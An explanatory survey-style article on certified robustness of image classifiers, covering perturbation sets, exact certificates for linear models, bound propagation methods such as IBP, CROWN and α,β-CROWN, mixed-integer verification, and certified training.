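# Certified robustness to localized and whole-input perturbations

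## What the attacker may change and what a certificate proves

Certified robustness is the study of mathematical guarantees that a classifier's output will stay the same when someone tampers with its input. These guarantees are needed because attackers can make a classifier give a wrong label by altering its input, often too slightly for a person to notice. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. Most of the research concerns neural networks that classify images, and most of it uses a few standard image datasets: MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits, 28×28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of object, 32×32 pixels) and ImageNet (larger photographs in many more classes).

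No guarantee can cover every alteration, because an attacker who may replace the whole image can turn a cat into a truck, and then the label should change. Each proof therefore starts from a statement of what the attacker may do. For example, one attacker may change every pixel slightly, while another may change five pixels to any value but must leave the rest alone. The second attacker is often no easier to rule out with an automated proof, even though it controls far fewer input dimensions.

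### Margins, certificates and failed attacks

An image x is a list of numbers. With V pixels and C colour channels the list has V·C entries, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, which makes 784 for an MNIST image and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. The classifier f turns this list into one score per class and outputs the class y with the highest score. Write B(x) for the perturbation set of x, meaning all the altered images that the attacker can produce from it. For a rival class j, the margin at an altered image x′ is

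m_j(x′) = f_y(x′) − f_j(x′).

When some margin drops below zero, a rival has overtaken y and the label changes. A certificate is a proof that

m_j(x′) > 0 for every x′ in B(x) and every class j other than y.

*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, treats certification as a minimisation problem in which one finds the lowest margin anywhere in B(x) and checks whether it is positive. The exact minimum is usually infeasible to compute, but a provable lower bound is enough if it is positive.

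A certificate shows that the label is stable, but a stable label can be wrong. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a classifier that always outputs the same class. Every image gets a certificate, even though most of the labels are wrong. The paper also points out that when an attacker alters an image before it reaches the classifier, the image's wrong label can still have a valid certificate. Researchers can discard such cases from a test set because they know the correct labels, but a deployed system has no known labels to check against.

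An attack program searches B(x) for an image with a negative margin. Finding one proves that the classifier is not robust at x, but failing to find one does not prove that it is robust, because a different search might succeed. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports an example on CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks on a few pixels. A search that follows the gradient (the direction in which the scores change fastest) failed to break 75–84% of the test images, while a random search on the same networks failed on only 35–61%. The networks had been trained against the gradient search itself, and their gradients had become misleading.

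Defences against patches, which are stickers or painted regions placed on an image, have the same history. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) tested a published defence that damps sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. With a 42×42 patch, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 78% under a standard attack but fell to 14% when the attack took the damping into account.

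Attacks give an upper bound on a classifier's true robustness, and certificates give a lower bound. When the two are far apart, the bounds alone don't show whether the attack was weak or the proof was loose.

### Four perturbation sets

Write x_i for a single number in the image and x_v for all the channels of pixel v together. Altered images always stay in the valid range from 0 to 1. The sets that matter most are these:

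- Uniform (L∞): |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every i.
- L2: the square root of Σ_i (x′_i − x_i)² is at most r.
- Sparse (L0): x′_v ≠ x_v for at most t pixels v.
- Patch: for some position of an n×n square, x′_v = x_v at every pixel v outside the square.

The uniform and L2 attackers may change every pixel, but the overall change is limited in size. The sparse and patch attackers may change only a small part of the image, but by any amount, so a pixel can go from black to white. Chiang and colleagues argue that patches are the more realistic threat to cameras in the physical world, because a person who puts a sticker on a road sign fully controls that small region but can't change the rest of the scene.

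*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) notes that a patch attack is a sparse attack in which the altered pixels must also sit together. A certificate against any 25 altered pixels therefore covers every 5×5 patch, but the converse does not hold, because 25 altered pixels may be scattered across the image. A certificate against 5×5 patches does cover odd shapes that fit inside the square, because the attacker may leave some of the square unchanged.

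A colour pixel holds a red, a green and a blue value, so changing all three could count as one unit of the budget t or as three. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, count it as one, following a convention of Carlini and Wagner, and mention that Papernot and colleagues had counted the channels separately. The formula above also counts it as one, so an attacker with t = 5 on a CIFAR-10 image controls 15 numbers. A per-pixel certificate for t = 5 implies the per-channel certificate for t = 5, because five channel values touch at most five pixels, but the per-channel certificate does not imply the per-pixel one.

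The word "global" is even more confusing, because the literature uses it in two unrelated senses. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, call a perturbation global when it covers the whole of one image and regional when it covers only part. But "global robustness" usually means robustness at every possible input, as in Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*. No useful classifier is robust at every input, because some inputs lie right on the border between two classes, where the slightest change alters the predicted class. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore require stability only at inputs where the classifier's margin is at least some threshold δ. Cullen and colleagues describe another solution, in which the classifier abstains in a strip between the classes. A certificate as defined above concerns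 one original image x and its surroundings, so it is a local guarantee even when the attacker may alter all 3,072 numbers.

### Counting the boxes

A box is a set in which each dimension ranges over its own interval, independently of the others. Bound propagation, a common method that computes guaranteed limits on a network's values layer by layer, can start directly from these intervals. It is therefore useful to describe any perturbation set by how many boxes it contains, how many dimensions can vary in each box, and how far each of them can move.

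The uniform set is a single box. Every dimension is free and none moves by more than ε.

With a patch, fix the position first. Pixels under the patch range from 0 to 1, pixels elsewhere have intervals of zero length, and the result is again one box. The attacker also chooses the position, however, and an n×n square fits into an m×m image in (m − n + 1)² ways. For a 5×5 patch on a 32×32 image that makes 28² = 784 boxes. (That MNIST images happen to have 784 pixels is a coincidence.)

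The sparse set has one box for each choice of t pixels out of V, and the number of boxes grows rapidly with t. In a 28×28 image there are 784 ways to choose one pixel, 306,936 ways to choose two, about 80 million ways to choose three, and about 2.4×10¹² ways to choose five. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the five-pixel figure to motivate its method. At one millisecond per box, a verifier would finish the 784 patch positions in under a second but would need about 77 years for the five-pixel sets. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) puts the practical limit of checking box by box at two pixels.

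| Perturbation set | Boxes | Dimensions each box frees | How far each can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, ε = 0.007, 28×28 grey image | 1 | 784 of 784 | 0.007 up or down |
| 5×5 patch, 32×32 colour image | 784 | 75 of 3,072 | anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| Five free pixels, 28×28 grey image | about 2.4×10¹² | 5 of 784 | anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| L2, radius r | not a finite union of boxes | all | up to r, at the expense of the others |

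The attackers in the uniform and five-pixel rows have roughly the same power, if power is crudely measured by the total change each can make. The uniform attacker can change all 784 pixels by 0.007 each, for a total of about 5.5, and the five-pixel attacker can reach a total of at most 5. However, a single box describes every change the uniform attacker can make, while it takes trillions of boxes to describe those available to the five-pixel attacker.

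Checking a single large box that encloses all the small ones does not work, as *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) explains. Every pixel is free in some box, so the smallest box that encloses the sparse set is the entire space of images, and no useful classifier gives every image the same label. The same problem arises for patches that may sit anywhere, since every pixel lies under some patch position. The underlying geometric fact is that the sparse set is not convex. If two images each differ from the original in one pixel, and those pixels are different, then their average differs from the original in two pixels and falls outside the set for t = 1.

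The L2 set is a convex ball, but its dimensions are not independent. An attacker who changes one pixel by the full radius r cannot change any others. The largest uniform box inside a ball of radius r has ε = r/√d, where d is the number of dimensions (ignoring the limits at 0 and 1). For a CIFAR-10 image √d is about 55, so an L2 certificate with r = 0.5 yields a uniform certificate with ε of only about 0.009, a little over two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Cullen and colleagues give the general conversion between such norms, and warn that an attacker who works in a different norm from the certified one may evade the guarantee. Sparse attacks can do this easily. Changing one greyscale pixel from black to white is a change of L2 length 1, so the r = 0.5 certificate does not rule out even a one-pixel attack.

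### Complete, incomplete and probabilistic certificates

A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves that no image in B(x) changes the label or produces one that does. For example, the method of Deng and colleagues quickly computes lower limits on the margin, splits any case where the limit is not positive into smaller cases, and uses an exact optimisation solver for the last unresolved ones. The guarantee in their theorems is only as good as the solver. Complete verification can also be slow. Li and colleagues note that exact verification is NP-complete for the standard networks they consider, so the running time of known methods can grow exponentially with network size.

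An incomplete verifier is faster than a complete one but may not reach a decision. Any proof it returns is as valid as any other. If it returns no proof, the label may really be able to change, or the verifier's lower limit may just have been too low. For one well-studied family of approximations, which replaces each bend in the network with a few straight lines, Li and colleagues report that the largest provable ε is typically 1.5 to 5 times smaller than with a complete verifier.

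A probabilistic certificate has a small chance α of being wrong, often about 0.1%. These certificates are mostly used for smoothed classifiers, which run a base model on many noisy or partly hidden copies of the image and take a vote. Levine and Feizi, for instance, cannot run the base model on every possible way of hiding pixels, so they sample and bound the error statistically. The chance α comes from the verifier's random draws and is not the fraction of attacks that succeed. *(De)Randomized Smoothing* removes α by restricting the ways of hiding a region until there are few enough to run them all and count the votes exactly.

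Even a deterministic proof depends on the arithmetic of the computer that produced it, and computers round numbers. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which researchers exploited rounding errors to fool complete verifiers. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) cites a benchmark that Manino and colleagues designed to expose such errors, on which 3% of the verifiers' verdicts were wrong.

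### Whose robustness the proof concerns

Some proofs concern a network that has already been trained, perhaps with no thought of verification, and the verifier has to take it as it is. In the annual VNN-COMP competition, organisers and participants supply networks and properties, and tools try to prove or refute those properties. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part and that there were 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks.

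Other proofs apply to classifiers designed to make such proofs possible. Chiang and colleagues do this through training, by rewarding a high guaranteed margin so that even a crude verifier succeeds afterwards. Smoothing instead changes the classifier itself, and the certificate applies only to the resulting vote. The base model may be as fragile as ever, and deploying it without the vote provides no guarantee.

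A high certified score for a purpose-built classifier shows that robust classifiers of that kind exist, but not that anyone could prove the same robustness for a network a company already uses.

### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the usual summary figure. It is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that also have a certificate for a stated perturbation set. Correctness is required because a classifier that always outputs one class certifies every image, but it labels only 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set correctly, whose ten classes are equally common. For a deterministic method, certified accuracy is a guaranteed minimum for accuracy on those test images under any attack from the stated set, but the guarantee does not cover images outside the test set.

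A certified accuracy applies only to its stated perturbation set, so scores for different sets may not be comparable. Suppose one classifier has 60% certified accuracy against uniform changes of 2/255 and another has 40% against 5×5 patches. These scores don't show which classifier is more robust. The patch attacker can blacken a corner of the image, the uniform attacker can alter every pixel at once, and neither can do what the other does. Neither set contains the other, so neither score limits the other. Comparison is only safe where one set lies inside another. For example, 25 free pixels can be anywhere, including in a 5×5 patch, so the same classifier cannot have a higher true robust accuracy against them than against the patch. Even then, the certified figures may come out in the opposite order if one proof is much looser.

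Scores can also vary widely for a single kind of set. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, and ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2025, on 100 test images for each. As ε rose from 0.006 to 0.008, the average share of images with a certificate fell from 81.6% to 22.3%, so a researcher who chooses ε can make the same networks look excellent or poor. At ε = 0.007 the average was 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between seeds, although the networks' ordinary accuracies were almost identical. Le and Cao compare this spread with eleven papers that claim improvements of roughly 2 to 10 points without reporting confidence intervals. The comparison is troubling but perhaps slightly unfair, because their ten networks had ordinary training, while several of the eleven papers train networks specifically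 for certification. Le and Cao did not test whether certified scores vary as much between seeds for networks trained that way.

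## A linear classifier, where every bound is exact

For a linear classifier, unlike for most neural networks, a short formula gives the exact lowest margin in each of the four sets. So if a linear classifier has a better bound against one attacker than against another, the difference is due to its actual robustness, not to a looser proof.

A linear classifier scores a class by multiplying each input number by a weight and adding up the results, plus a constant. The margin of the predicted class over one rival is then also a weighted sum:

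m(x) = wᵀx + b = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + b.

Each weight w_i is the predicted class's weight minus the rival's, and d is the number of input dimensions. If the attacker adds δ_i to each x_i, the margin changes by wᵀδ, the sum of the products w_i·δ_i. D is the largest drop in the margin that the attacker can force, and a certificate exists exactly when D < m(x). With more than two classes, the inequality has to hold for every rival, each with its own w. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) gives this multiclass condition for the uniform and L2 sets.

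### The worst case for each set

A uniform attacker does best by moving every x_i by the full ε against the sign of its weight. Each move costs the margin ε|w_i|, so

D = ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same formula and notes that each coordinate has a small effect, but the total can exceed the margin. For example, if an image has 3,072 coordinates, each with a weight of size 0.1, and ε = 0.01, each coordinate shifts the margin by 0.001, but together they shift it by about 3.

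An L2 attacker has a total length r to spend. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, wᵀδ is never larger in size than the length of w times the length of δ, and it reaches that size when δ points directly against w. So

D = r·√(w₁² + … + w_d²).

Both formulas ignore the limits on pixel values. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, likewise call the two attacks optimal only if one ignores the valid pixel range. A pixel at 0.05 cannot fall by 0.2, so near the limits the true damage may be smaller than the formula gives. The certificate is still valid but may understate the classifier's robustness. The uniform case is easy to correct by replacing ε with the largest possible change in the harmful direction for any pixel that cannot change by the full ε.

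For the sparse set, let c_v be the most that the margin can drop when pixel v alone changes. If a grey pixel has a positive weight, the attacker sets it to 0 and the margin drops by w_v·x_v. If the weight is negative, the attacker sets the pixel to 1 and the drop is |w_v|(1 − x_v). For a colour pixel, c_v is the sum over its three channels. Drops from different pixels simply add up, so an attacker with t pixels picks the t largest:

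D = the sum of the t largest c_v.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove this for any range of pixel values. In their example, three inputs between −1 and 1 start at −0.3, 0 and 0.65 and have weights 2, −3 and 7. The third input can fall by 1.65, so it contributes 7 × 1.65 = 11.55, while the others contribute 1.4 and 3. With t = 2 the worst drop is 14.55. The trillions of five-pixel boxes in an MNIST image therefore cause no trouble here, since sorting 784 numbers finds the worst one. (Verifiers also use this rule inside deep networks, but only on linear approximations of the network.)

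For a patch, the damage at one position is the sum of the c_v inside the window, and D is the largest such sum over all permitted windows.

### Two models with the same uniform bound

Two linear classifiers both have a margin of 2 on a 10×10 grey image with every pixel at 0.5. Model A gives each of the 100 pixels a weight of 0.1. Model B gives four pixels a weight of 2.5 each and the rest a weight of zero. The weights in each model add up to 10, so lowering every pixel by ε reduces either margin by 10ε, and neither prediction changes for any ε below 0.2.

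The other bounds are very different. The weights of A have Euclidean length 1 and those of B have length 5, so A tolerates L2 changes below 2 and B only those below 0.4. When the attacker may set pixels freely, changing one pixel lowers A's margin by at most 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Changing 39 pixels lowers it by at most 1.95, and changing a fortieth can bring it to exactly zero. Changing one of B's four important pixels can lower its margin by 1.25, so B tolerates one arbitrary pixel change but not two.

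The position of B's four weights has not mattered so far, but it does for patches. If the weights form a 2×2 block, a 2×2 patch can cover all four and lower the margin by 5, to −3. If they are at the four corners of the image, a 2×2 patch reaches at most one, and the margin falls only to 0.75. Even a 9×9 patch covers just one corner, so this version of B keeps its label when the attacker controls any 9×9 square, or 81 of the 100 pixels. An attacker who can change any two pixels still flips the label by choosing two corners.

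| | Model A | Model B, weights in a block | Model B, weights in the corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform change | below 0.2 | below 0.2 | below 0.2 |
| L2 change | below 2 | below 0.4 | below 0.4 |
| Arbitrary pixels anywhere | 39 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest square patch survived | 6×6 | 1×1 | 9×9 |

All three classifiers are equally robust by their uniform certificates alone. B with its weights in the corners ranks first if only patch certificates are compared, although changing two pixels is enough to break it.

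The damage can depend on both the number of free dimensions and their position. For model A only the number matters, since all its pixels are alike. An L2 attacker who may change only 64 of the pixels needs a change of length 2.5 instead of 2, whichever 64 they are. For model B the answer depends on whether those 64 include any of the four pixels that matter. If they include none, changing them cannot move the margin. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that if a linear classifier's attacker may move only within a random m-dimensional subspace, the L2 change it needs grows by a factor of about √(d/m), with high probability. Restricting the attacker to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions thus makes the required change only about ten times longer. But the directions in a random subspace mix all the pixels, so they nearly always give the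 attacker some access to the heavy weights, while a fixed set of pixels may give none.

### Spread weights and concentrated weights

Model A's bound is better or equal in every row except the last, but spreading the weights out may not always be the better design. The example gives both models the same total weight for the same margin, which real data may not allow. If many pixels each carry only a little evidence about the class, a classifier that relies on them needs a large total weight to reach a given margin, and uniform changes then do more damage.

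Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, study an artificial two-class problem where this conflict arises. One feature is +1 or −1 and usually matches the label, while d other features are mostly noise and lean towards the label by an amount proportional to 1/√d. A classifier that uses only the strong feature resists any uniform change below 1, but an attacker can defeat it by changing that feature by 1. A classifier that adds up the weak features can absorb a total change on the order of √d, but a uniform shift on the order of 1/√d cancels the evidence it relies on. They prove that, for suitable attack sizes, no classifier has an average error below 50% across the two attacks, which is the error rate of always giving the same answer. They acknowledge that such distributions are much simpler than real data, so the theorem does not show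 that the conflict is this severe for photographs.

The same considerations apply to training. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) connects the most robust linear classifier to the one that separates the training data with the smallest weights. The type of attack determines how to measure the size of the weights. For uniform changes, the size is the sum of the absolute weights, and for L2 changes it is their Euclidean length. For an attacker with a limited total change (the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixels), it is the largest absolute weight.

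Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, tested this on spam and on PDF files carrying malware. The spam filter looked for 200 words, and the attacker tried to get past it by adding or removing as few as possible. Among several linear classifiers, the one trained with a penalty on its largest weight lost accuracy most slowly as the number of changes grew. They also measured how evenly each classifier spread its weights, on a scale where model A would score 1 and model B 0.04. On the PDF data, this score ranked two classifiers in the wrong order because it counted the weights as if the attacker could both add and remove keywords, when the attacker could not safely remove them. The contributions c_v avoid this mistake because they depend on which changes the attacker can make.

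Researchers disagree somewhat about whether setting many weights to zero helps. Steunou and colleagues first project each image onto a few directions, and argue that directions with many zero weights enlarge both the uniform and the L2 certificates. The L2 claim seems too strong, because their formulation requires the weights in each direction to have Euclidean length 1, so setting some to zero forces the others to grow. With a single direction and a fixed classifier on top, an L2 change can do the same damage however many weights are zero. Guo and colleagues conclude that sparse weights help linear classifiers against uniform changes but probably not against L2 changes. In deep networks, they found that moderate sparsity helps against both, but extreme sparsity makes the networks easier to attack.

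### Converting one certificate into another

The table lists, for grey images, the conversions that hold for any classifier because one set lies inside another, and compares what they give for models A and B with the exact bounds. (The radii are upper limits that the change must stay below.)

| Certificate | What it always implies | Model A: implied, exact | Model B: implied, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
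| Uniform, ε | L2 with r = ε | 0.2, 2 | 0.2, 0.4 |
| L2, r | uniform with ε = r/√d | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.04, 0.2 |
| L2, r | t arbitrary pixels, if √t ≤ r | 15 pixels, 39 | none, 1 |
| Sparse, t pixels | n×n patch, if n² ≤ t | 6×6, 6×6 | 1×1, 1×1 or 9×9 |
| Patch, n×n | one arbitrary pixel | 1, 39 | 1, 1 |

The third conversion allows for pixels that change from 0 to 1. In the example, pixels start at 0.5 and can change by at most 0.5, so the condition becomes 0.5√t < r, which gives 15 pixels for A.

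The loss from converting an L2 bound to a uniform one depends on the classifier. Model A loses nothing, because its worst L2 attack already changes every pixel equally, but model B loses a factor of five. The loss is at most a factor of √d. This limit matters for smoothed classifiers because their certificates are usually in L2. The patch conversion in the last row is weak for any patch smaller than the image, since such a patch can't cover two pixels in opposite corners.

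A certificate for one kind of perturbation sometimes implies none for another. A uniform certificate with ε below 0.5 does not cover an arbitrary change to even one pixel, because every pixel can move by at least 0.5 in one direction. Conversely, a sparse or patch certificate implies no uniform or L2 certificate, because an attacker can leave the certified set by changing every pixel by a tiny amount.

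Linear classifiers allow stronger conversions because their decision boundary is flat. If two altered images are on the same side of a flat boundary, so is every mixture of them. A certificate therefore extends to the convex hull of its set, which consists of all mixtures of the images in the set. Tramèr and Boneh use this to show that a linear classifier robust to two kinds of norm-bounded change is also robust to blends of the two. For the sparse set, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen derived the exact hull. When all pixels start at 0.5, it contains every valid image whose total change is at most 0.5t. Model A's certificate for 39 pixels then covers any total change up to 19.5, including a uniform change of 0.195, just short of the exact limit of 0.2. Model B's certificate for one pixel gives a uniform bound of only 0.005.

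Two certificates together can prove more than either does alone. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) calculate the L2 radius that follows from a limit ε₁ on the total change and a limit ε on the uniform change. For linear classifiers, this radius is approximately √(ε₁·ε). Model B tolerates a total change of 0.8 and a uniform change of 0.2, which gives 0.4, exactly its true L2 bound. For a classifier that may not be linear, their formula gives only 0.21 from the same two limits. The gap tends to widen with the number of dimensions, and at CIFAR-10 size the linear radius can be up to 5.3 times larger.

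Many neural networks are piecewise linear, so the stronger conversion applies to them only while the altered image stays within one linear piece. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) considers a total change of 12 and a uniform change of 8/255, for which the linear formula gives an L2 radius of about 0.6. The paper treats this figure as a rule of thumb for networks, because the general formula guarantees only about 0.22 for images the size of CIFAR-10's.

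To get a proof, Croce and Hein trained networks to have larger linear pieces around the training images. Of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, they certified 35.4% against total changes up to 2, L2 changes up to 0.1 and uniform changes up to 2/255, all at once. Networks that earlier methods had trained for certification in one norm reached at most 2%. Those networks may have been more robust than their certificates showed. One had no certificates for all three limits together, but attacks produced a wrong label on only 51.9% of the images, so almost half may have been robust.

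## Small changes to every pixel, checked by bound propagation

Most neural networks have no short formula for the lowest margin because they alternate weighted sums with a nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Bound propagation instead carries lower and upper limits through the layers until it reaches a lower limit on the margin. For uniform perturbations, the starting limits for each pixel are x_i − ε and x_i + ε, or 0 and 1 where those are tighter.

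### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the cheapest version and keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. Suppose the i-th input to a layer lies within r_i of a midpoint c_i. A neuron that computes s = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + b has the midpoint w₁c₁ + … + w_d·c_d + b, and its value lies within

|w₁|r₁ + … + |w_d|r_d

of that midpoint. (With every r_i equal to ε, this is the formula for the worst uniform attack on a linear classifier.) If the resulting limits are l and u, the ReLU's output z = max(s, 0) lies between max(l, 0) and max(u, 0).

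The limits on first-layer neurons are exact, because the pixels vary independently. Later limits may be too wide, as a network with two inputs and two neurons shows:

s₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.9, s₂ = x₁ − x₂ + 0.1, m = 0.5 − z₁ − z₂.

Both inputs start at 0.5, so s₁ and s₂ are both 0.1 and the margin m is 0.3. With ε = 0.1, each input can change by up to 0.1, so s₁ and s₂ can each change by up to 0.2. They therefore range from −0.1 to 0.3, and z₁ and z₂ range from 0 to 0.3. IBP then gives a lower bound of 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.1 on the margin, which is negative and so does not certify robustness.

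The true lowest margin is 0.1. IBP's lower bound is too low because it combines two events that cannot happen together. The first neuron reaches 0.3 only when x₂ is 0.6, and the second only when x₂ is 0.4.

### Linear bounds

CROWN (Zhang et al., 2018) and DeepPoly (Singh et al., 2019) avoid much of this error by tracking how each neuron depends on the inputs. They bound each ReLU between two straight lines instead of two constants.

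A ReLU is stable if its input cannot change sign within the perturbation set. It then outputs either s or zero throughout, so it needs no approximation. It is unstable if l < 0 < u, and in that case

αs ≤ z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. For the lower line, DeepPoly and the usual form of CROWN choose α = 1 if u is larger than |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which leaves the smaller area between the lines.

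The verifier then works backwards from the margin. Where a neuron lowers the margin it substitutes the upper line, and where a neuron raises the margin it substitutes the lower one. In the example both neurons lower the margin, and both have the upper line 0.75(s + 0.1). Therefore

m ≥ 0.5 − 0.75(s₁ + 0.1) − 0.75(s₂ + 0.1) = 0.35 − 0.75(s₁ + s₂).

Since s₁ + s₂ = 2x₁ − 0.8, the second input cancels out and this simplifies to m ≥ 0.95 − 1.5x₁. The largest possible x₁ is 0.6, so the margin is at least 0.05 and the image is certified.

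| Method | Lower limit on the margin at ε = 0.1 | Proves robustness for ε below |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | −0.1 | 0.075 |
| Linear bounds | 0.05 | 0.117 |
| Exact minimum | 0.1 | 0.15 |

In a deeper network, the verifier also needs the bounds l and u for neurons in the intermediate layers. CROWN gets them by repeating the backward substitution for each layer, so it takes considerably more computation than IBP.

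### Wide sums, unstable ReLUs and depth

A small ε can produce wide limits on a neuron's value, because every input that can change adds to the sum. If a neuron takes in all 784 pixels of an MNIST image with weights of size 0.05, then ε = 0.01 lets its value move by 0.39 in either direction. Its ReLU is unstable unless the value on the original image is at least 0.39 from zero. At ε = 0.1, the value can move by 3.9.

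IBP's error grows with depth even when every ReLU is stable. Suppose each layer replaces two values, a and b, with a + b and a − b. Two such layers give 2a and 2b, so the true widths double every two layers. IBP doubles its widths at every layer because it adds half-widths regardless of the signs of the weights. After ten layers, the true widths have grown 32-fold and IBP's 1,024-fold. Linear bounds are exact on this network because backward substitution writes the outputs in terms of a and b, and the terms with opposite signs cancel.

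Linear bounds lose precision only at unstable ReLUs. The upper line is too high by as much as u|l|/(u − l), which is 0.075 in the two-neuron example. This slack widens the limits on the next layer, which can make more ReLUs unstable and so widen the limits on later layers further.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured the combined effect on small MNIST networks. For 100 images, they compared the exact size of the smallest successful attack with the lower bounds from several incomplete verifiers. Under uniform changes, the best lower bound was less than half the true value, and the gap was larger in deeper networks. The bounds were weak partly because none of the networks had been trained for these verifiers.

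### Exact answers from integer programming

To remove the error, a complete verifier considers both states of each unstable ReLU. Tjeng and colleagues did this by turning the network into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU gets a variable a that is either 0 or 1, with the constraints

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ s − l(1 − a).

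With a = 0, these constraints force z to be 0, and with a = 1, they force z to equal s. If a could also take fractional values, the constraints would allow the whole triangle between the ReLU's graph and its upper line. Requiring a to be a whole number therefore makes the answer exact, but it also makes the computation slow, since k unstable ReLUs have up to 2^k combinations of states.

Tight limits on a ReLU's input shorten the search because they can show that the ReLU is stable, and a stable ReLU needs no binary variable. Tjeng and colleagues first computed limits with interval arithmetic, then ran a slower linear program only for ReLUs whose input could still be either positive or negative. On one MNIST network, the whole procedure averaged 3.5 seconds per image. The average rose to 4,598 seconds when they replaced l and u with −M and M, as some earlier verifiers had done.

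The number of unstable ReLUs predicted running time much better than network size did. The table gives averages for MNIST at ε = 0.1, with a 1,200-second limit on each solve. Certified training here means training a network to have good bounds, and adversarial training means training it on attacked images.

| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, certified | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |
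| Small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
| One hidden layer, certified with a different relaxation | 500 | 298 | 312 |

The network with 500 ReLUs took almost seven times as long to verify as the one with 48,064. The verifier could not rule out any rival classes in advance for the 500-ReLU network, but it ruled out about seven of the nine on average for the largest network.

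Tjeng and colleagues tested the small certified network on every image in the MNIST test set at ε = 0.1. They found that 4.38% of the images were misclassified or open to attack, and proved the rest robust. At ε = 0.4, the same method found a true error of 48.98%, while a standard gradient attack had found only 39.22%. The attack therefore missed vulnerabilities in almost a tenth of the test images.

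### Branching on unstable ReLUs

α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, also splits cases, but bounds each case with linear bounds instead of handing the whole problem to a solver. The two-neuron network shows the procedure at ε = 0.12, where the plain linear bound is −0.01 and proves nothing.

The verifier first splits on the sign of s₁. If s₁ ≤ 0, then z₁ is zero and z₂ is at most 0.34, so the margin is at least 0.16 and this case is finished. If s₁ ≥ 0, then z₁ equals s₁, but the lower bound on the margin stays at −0.01 because the remaining slack is in the other neuron, so the verifier splits on s₂ as well. If both neurons are on, the margin is exactly 1.3 − 2x₁, which is at least 0.06. If only the first is on, the margin is at least 0.16. The margin is positive in every case, so the image is certified.

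The last of these limits sets z₂ to zero but still allows inputs for which s₂ is positive, although the case excludes them. The verifier corrects this by adding β·s₂ to the margin, where β ≥ 0 is the β in its name. Since s₂ ≤ 0 in this case, the added term cannot raise the margin, so any lower limit on the sum is also a lower limit on the margin. With β = 1 the sum is 0.5 − s₁ + s₂ = 1.5 − 2x₂, and the limit improves from 0.16 to 0.26. In a large network, such improvements can finish a case that would otherwise need more splits.

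The tool's developers describe it in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It adjusts the slopes α of the lower lines by gradient ascent, computes the bounds on a graphics processor, and adds further constraints (cutting planes) to tighten them. For smaller networks it can also use integer programming. Other verifiers split the range of an input instead of a ReLU, which is more practical when few inputs can vary.

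Branching removes the approximation error only if it finishes. Each split can double the number of open cases, so on a hard image the verifier may run out of time or memory before it decides every case.

### Training networks that are easy to bound

Robust training aims to reduce the loss on the worst image in the perturbation set. Finding that image is as hard as computing an exact certificate, so training uses an estimate of its loss. Adversarial training runs an attack and uses the loss on the image it finds, which is a lower bound on the worst loss. Certified training computes the loss from the lower bounds on the margins, which gives an upper bound on the worst loss. Reducing this upper bound during training increases the provable margins.

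De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that the loosest bounds, those of IBP, have worked best for training because they change more smoothly as the weights change. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite two findings that help explain this. Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter relaxations make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimise, and Mao and colleagues found that training with IBP produces networks on which IBP is more accurate.

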